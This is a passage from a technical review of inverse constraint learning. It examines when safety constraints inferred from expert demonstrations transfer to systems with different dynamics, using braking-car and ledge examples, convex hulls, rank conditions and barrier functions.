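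Their guarantee assumes that tasks are independent draws from some distribution. If T is the episode length and ε the accuracy, the number of tasks needed grows with T²/ε² and with the logarithm of the number of candidate costs. With that many tasks, the learned policies with high probability fall short of the experts' reward by at most 2εT on average. The policies' true cost exceeds the experts' by at most 3εT, plus a training error that shrinks with more rounds.

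This guarantee assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics. But the counting argument treats each task as one random draw, and it seems to work equally well if each draw has its own transition law. An engineer who sampled cars from a fleet could then expect the constraint to work on average for other cars in that fleet, but the guarantee would not cover lorries.

Kim and colleagues also state a condition under which the experts determine the true cost up to scale. There must be as many distinct experts as state-action pairs, each expert must use the whole budget and visit every pair, and none may be a mixture of the others. In the discounted problem, the shaping ambiguity remains even under this condition, because no number of tasks under P can reveal a shaping term whose V averages zero over the starting states. The condition also excludes experts who obey a hard constraint, because they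 never visit the forbidden pairs.

### A safe set made from the experts' averages

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* does without the rewards. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features. Let f(π) be the expected discounted totals of those features under a policy π. Given safe experts π₁, …, πₖ, the method permits any policy with

f(π) = w₁f(π₁) + … + wₖf(πₖ), where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to one.

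The cost of such a policy is the same weighted average of the experts' costs, so it can't exceed the budget. The permitted totals form a convex hull, and an ordinary constrained solver can use the linear inequalities that define its faces.

The paper states this result for new rewards under identical dynamics, but the safety argument does not depend on P. If a policy's feature totals under P′ lie inside the hull, its true cost under P′ is within the same budget. The engineer only has to describe the hull completely, including any equations that every policy satisfied automatically under P. This is therefore one of the few constructions whose safety carries over to arbitrary dynamics, provided the features are adequate.

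However, it can lose a lot of reward. In the left/right example, suppose the features count how often the agent goes right, goes left, is at F and is at G. The expert goes left and reaches G. After the swap, no policy can do both, so the hull permits nothing. If the features count only visits to F and G, the hull permits going right, which now leads to G. That is correct if the expert was avoiding F, but if the expert was obeying a rule against going right, the agent breaks that rule, because these two features cannot express it.

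The paper proves that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs explains every expert's behaviour and makes that policy unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only mix old behaviours and may do very badly on a new task. Their learner can go beyond such mixtures because it is given the rewards and considers a limited class of costs, but it depends on the true cost being in that class.

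If the experts are optimal and rewards are linear in the features, the reward lost by staying within the hull tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate. This can take a long time because the true safe set may have on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ corners for n constraints and d features, or about 100,000 if both are ten. The paper reports safe transfer to other tasks and environments in experiments with grid worlds and a driving simulator.

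### Demonstrations before and after the swap

In the left/right example, a single demonstration after the swap is enough to distinguish the candidate constraints, which no number of demonstrations before the swap could do. An expert avoiding F now goes right, while an expert obeying the rule against going right still goes left. The third candidate, which penalises both F and going right, permits no action after the swap, so any demonstration refutes it.

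If the expert goes right, it will have gone left, gone right and visited G across the two environments, so a hard constraint can't forbid any of these. F must then be forbidden, because the expert passed up the extra reward before the swap. If the expert goes left instead, the demonstrations show that going left, F and G are all allowed, so going right must be forbidden.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for rewards. Their experts maximise the same unknown reward plus an entropy bonus, each under its own transition law. One expert identifies the reward up to shaping, and a second narrows this down to the shaping terms that the two laws share. With n states, only constants remain if and only if

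rank[E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2n − 1.

The matrix has 2n columns, but its rank is at most 2n − 1 because both laws share the constants. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank reached the maximum of 35 in all of them. The condition also held in a grid of 100 cells where the two laws differed only in the share of random moves, which was 40 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other.

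A small difference between the laws can meet this condition and still be of little use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with the two laws for a two-state environment. Under one, the agent lands in the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. Under the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state now raises it slightly. The rank condition holds however small this increase is. But neither expert has much influence over its next state, so the true reward and its exact opposite explain both experts almost equally well. In a third environment, where the agent does control its next state, it goes to the wrong one if it optimizes the reversed reward.

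Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how much the two experts' transition laws differ. The smallest angle is always zero because of the shared constants, so the second smallest shows whether the laws differ in every other direction. They prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any transition law if the experts' laws differ enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under that reward.

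### What a cost needs in addition

For a cost, the two experts' multipliers may differ. Suppose that the experts know the reward, have an entropy bonus and share one soft constraint. Each then behaves as if it were maximising r − λc, with a λ that depends on its environment. If another cost c̃ explains both experts, using multipliers λ̃₁ and λ̃₂, then

λ̃₁c̃ = λ₁c + (E − γP₁)V₁,

λ̃₂c̃ = λ₂c + (E − γP₂)V₂.

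Dividing each equation by its λ̃ and subtracting shows that

(λ₁/λ̃₁ − λ₂/λ̃₂) c

is a sum of shaping terms from the two laws. If the true cost can't be written as such a sum, the bracket must be zero. The rank condition then leaves only c̃ = mc + k, with a positive scale m and a constant k.

An engineer can handle both unknowns by setting the new budget to an expert's own cost under c̃. An expert whose constraint is active has a true cost of exactly b, so the new budget is mb + k/(1 − γ). Any policy's cost under c̃ is mC(π) + k/(1 − γ), which is within the new budget exactly when C(π) ≤ b, whatever the transition law. In principle, two experts can therefore be enough to recover a soft constraint that transfers to any dynamics. The constraint has to be active in both environments, because an expert with a multiplier of zero provides no information about the cost. The derivation also assumes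 exact knowledge of the experts' policies, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's warning about nearly identical laws applies here.

Hard constraints work differently, because the experts' choices show only which pairs are permitted. In the left/right example, one demonstration after the swap was enough, even though there are too few actions to meet the rank condition.

Costs are also harder than rewards when part of the state, such as the wind, evolves on its own. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then identify the reward, even up to a constant, because a bonus that depends only on the wind is a shaping term under every law. In a grid with 400 states, they never recovered the reward, but four experts under different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal agent under a new distribution. By their test, this kind of transfer works if an expert in the target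 would not narrow down the possible rewards any further.

The leftover bonus is harmless in a reward because no policy can change the wind. A spurious cost for windy hours, however, uses up budget. In a windier target, it can make every policy appear over budget, and a spurious negative cost can hide a real violation. The test therefore guarantees the right ranking of policies but does not determine which of them are within budget.

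### Intersecting the tubes of several systems

For hard constraints on a system's state, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes learning one constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint marks as unsafe. Each exact backward reachable tube contains the failure set F, so the intersection of the tubes does too. The paper suggests that this intersection would approximate F.

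The intersection approximates F badly when the cars differ only in their brakes. Their tubes are nested, so the intersection is the tube of the car with the best brakes. At 10 m/s, cars that brake at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s² have tubes that extend 20, 10 and 5 metres from the wall. The intersection extends 5 metres, as it would if the engineer had observed only the third car. Bringing the edge to within one metre of the wall would take a car that brakes at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. The paper's illustration has the same structure, since it assumes that the most agile system's tube already equals F.

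The intersection works better if the systems avoid collisions in different ways. For example, suppose that instead of a wall, the cars face an obstacle that reaches one metre to either side of their path. One car can brake at 5 m/s² but cannot steer, and another can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² but cannot brake. The second car needs about 0.63 seconds to clear the obstacle.

| Speed | Braking car needs | Swerving car needs | Intersection extends |
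|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6.3 m | 6.3 m |

The intersection is now smaller than either tube but still larger than F. A car that could do both at once could escape from about 5.3 metres at 10 m/s.

The intersection can be useful even if it doesn't equal F. If one of the demonstrating systems can do everything the target can, its tube lies inside the target's. The intersection then does too, so a planner that looks far enough ahead loses no reward by using it in place of F. An engineer therefore gains more from one demonstrator as capable as the target than from many weaker ones.

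Intersecting learned constraints removes some errors and adds others. It removes false alarms, since a safe area that one expert never visited may lie on another's route. But it also drops any failure state that even one constraint misses. If each of ten constraints has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing a failure state, the intersection misses it about 18 per cent of the time. Training one classifier on the pooled demonstrations would mark the same set in the ideal case, because its score is infinite only where no expert goes. In Kim and colleagues' maze experiments, joint training beat two ways of combining separate networks. This suggests that pooling may work better in practice, although the experiments tested neither intersections nor different dynamics.

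### Recomputing what is safe for the target

A filter that checks only the next step needs the target's own tube. The engineer can compute this tube by treating the transferred set as the failure set and finding the states from which the target can't avoid it. If the transferred set is the stronger car's tube, this gives the weaker car its correct braking distance of 20 metres at 10 m/s. But the calculation can only add states, so if the transferred set is the weaker car's tube, the stronger car still has to brake at 20 metres.

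Control barrier functions show where the target's dynamics enter such a calculation. A barrier function B is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, a filter chooses the control u closest to the task controller's choice that satisfies

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which B changes.

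*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the inferred constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains B on those labels. The labels therefore depend on the demonstrator's dynamics, and both training and using B also require the equations of motion. Replacing only the equations doesn't adapt the filter to a new system. For the stronger car, B = x − v²/10, and at the edge of the safe set the condition requires braking at 5 m/s². The weaker car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², so no control available to it satisfies the condition there. If α(B) = B, the same is true at 10 m/s once the car is closer than 15 metres to the wall, and by then it can't avoid the crash.

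Retraining B with the weaker car's equations isn't enough either, because that state is still labelled safe in the old data. The engineer would first have to recompute the tube and relabel the states. Yang and Sibai kept the dynamics fixed in all their tests, but inaccurate labels still made the hardest system, the quadrotor, less safe. Its crash rate fell from 17 per cent to 1.5 per cent with the true labels.

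### Giving the dynamics their own term

Optimality conditions, the equations that a best trajectory must satisfy, separate the constraint from the dynamics more cleanly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) defines the unknown constraint on separate "constraint states", such as a robot's positions. The known equations of motion appear in the optimality conditions as a separate term. The method learns the constraint from points where a demonstration touches the constraint's boundary.

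A driver who stops with the bumper against the wall shows where the wall is, however good the brakes are. The constraint learned from that stop describes the wall, so a planner can combine it with another car's equations of motion. To find informative points, Qiu and colleagues sample several constraints that are consistent with the demonstrations so far. They find the boundary point with the greatest uncertainty, then request a demonstration between a start and a goal chosen so that the best path should touch that point. In simulations and on a robot arm, this method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

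Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to unknown dynamics with a method called Counterfactual KKT (the letters stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, after whom the optimality conditions are named). With f̂ as their learned model of the next state, they form for each step from x to x′

−r(x, u) + λc(x, u) + ν · (f̂(x, u) − x′),

and train the constraint so that the gradient of this expression is close to zero. The last term should account for what the expert's body can do, leaving the constraint to explain the rest. But Zhang and colleagues fit the multipliers ν separately at each step, because linking them over time made training unstable. That link is what would trace early braking back to a wall several seconds ahead.

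The counterfactual part, which uses simulated trajectories with higher reward than the expert's, also separates F from its tube in theory. Each trajectory covers a short window, and its reward includes an estimate of the reward after the window. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the true dynamics and the true future value, every trajectory with higher reward than the expert's must violate the constraint within the window. A trajectory that ends inside the tube without violating the constraint has no safe continuation, so its future value is minus infinity and its reward cannot exceed the expert's.

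In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate the future value from the rewards of an expert who has never been in the tube. The estimate can therefore give a fast car just short of the wall a high value, and the method may mark its state as forbidden. Training also raises the average cost over the whole window, including steps before the violation. Both approximations can make the constraint depend on the demonstrator's braking distance again, although Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states they mark do violate the constraint.

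The method performed well on the systems it learned from. On five simulated robots, it cut violations by between 35 and 97 per cent compared with an earlier offline method, which was also given 200,000 possibly unsafe transitions. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the form of the constraint in advance, they recovered a position limit of −3 as −2.98 on one robot but as −2.05 on another. The main experiments did not transfer any constraint to a system with different dynamics, so it is still untested whether the separation holds under these approximations.

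### Features that leave the dynamics out

The choice of inputs can achieve some of this separation without new equations. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics and on which the target can match the expert's behaviour. Jang and colleagues relied on a similar choice of features to split the reward into a task part and a residual. A cost that can depend only on position cannot contain a shaping term that varies with speed, which rules out many of the costs that would fail on another vehicle.

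Rolland and colleagues show how much restricting the reward can help, using a 400-state model of a firm's investments. Without restrictions, the relevant matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they restricted the reward to three accounting features, they could identify it exactly from two experts.

Restricting the learner's inputs works only if the engineer knows which variables the rule depends on. Suppose the true rule limits speed near a school. Careful drivers still pass the school, so a learner given only their positions will infer that driving there is always permitted. More demonstrations will reinforce the error, even if they come from other cars. Adding speed to the inputs makes the rule learnable, but the learner could again confuse a speed limit with a braking distance. Demonstrations from cars with different brakes then help distinguish the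 two, because only the braking distance changes from car to car.

### Planning for a set of transition laws

If the engineer doesn't know the target's dynamics precisely, the agent can plan for a whole set of transition laws. The policy then has to stay within budget under the worst law in the set. For a fixed policy, dynamic programming finds the worst case from

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ max Σ p(s′) V(s′),

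where the maximum runs over the next-state distributions p that the set allows for that pair. If the set contains all distributions within some distance of an estimate, the worst one moves as much probability as it can from cheap next states to expensive ones. This calculation lets the worst case differ freely from pair to pair. If a single cause, such as the same ice on every road, links the pairs, it can overstate the danger.

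Suppose a ledge takes four steps to cross, a fall costs 1 and ends the trip, and the budget is 0.2, without discounting. If the set allows up to a 5 per cent chance of slipping per step, the worst-case cost is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, and the agent may cross. At 8 per cent, which lies outside the set, the true cost is 0.28. The safety margin is small, because the cost exceeds the budget once the chance of slipping passes about 5.4 per cent. A larger set would protect the agent at 8 per cent, but would also make it avoid the ledge on days when the ledge is safe enough. A hard constraint would rule out the ledge if any slip were possible.

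Planning for a set of laws does not correct a wrongly learned cost. In the left/right example, suppose the set contains the laws from before and after the swap. If the learner has put the cost on going right, going left has zero cost under both laws, so the robust agent goes left and may end up in F. If the learner has correctly put the cost on F, each action leads to F under one of the two laws, so an agent with a budget of zero has no permitted action. It would have to find out which law applies before moving.

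The expert may also have been planning for uncertain dynamics. A driver whose car can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road may brake as if the road were icy and the car could manage only 2.5 m/s². The demonstrations look like those of a car with weaker brakes, and a learner that assumes the driver knew the road was dry infers a constraint that extends 20 metres from the wall instead of 10. To avoid this, the learner would need to know which set of transition laws the expert was planning for. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Xu and Liu among those that account for uncertainty while inferring constraints, and note that such methods still have to collect data by acting in the environment.
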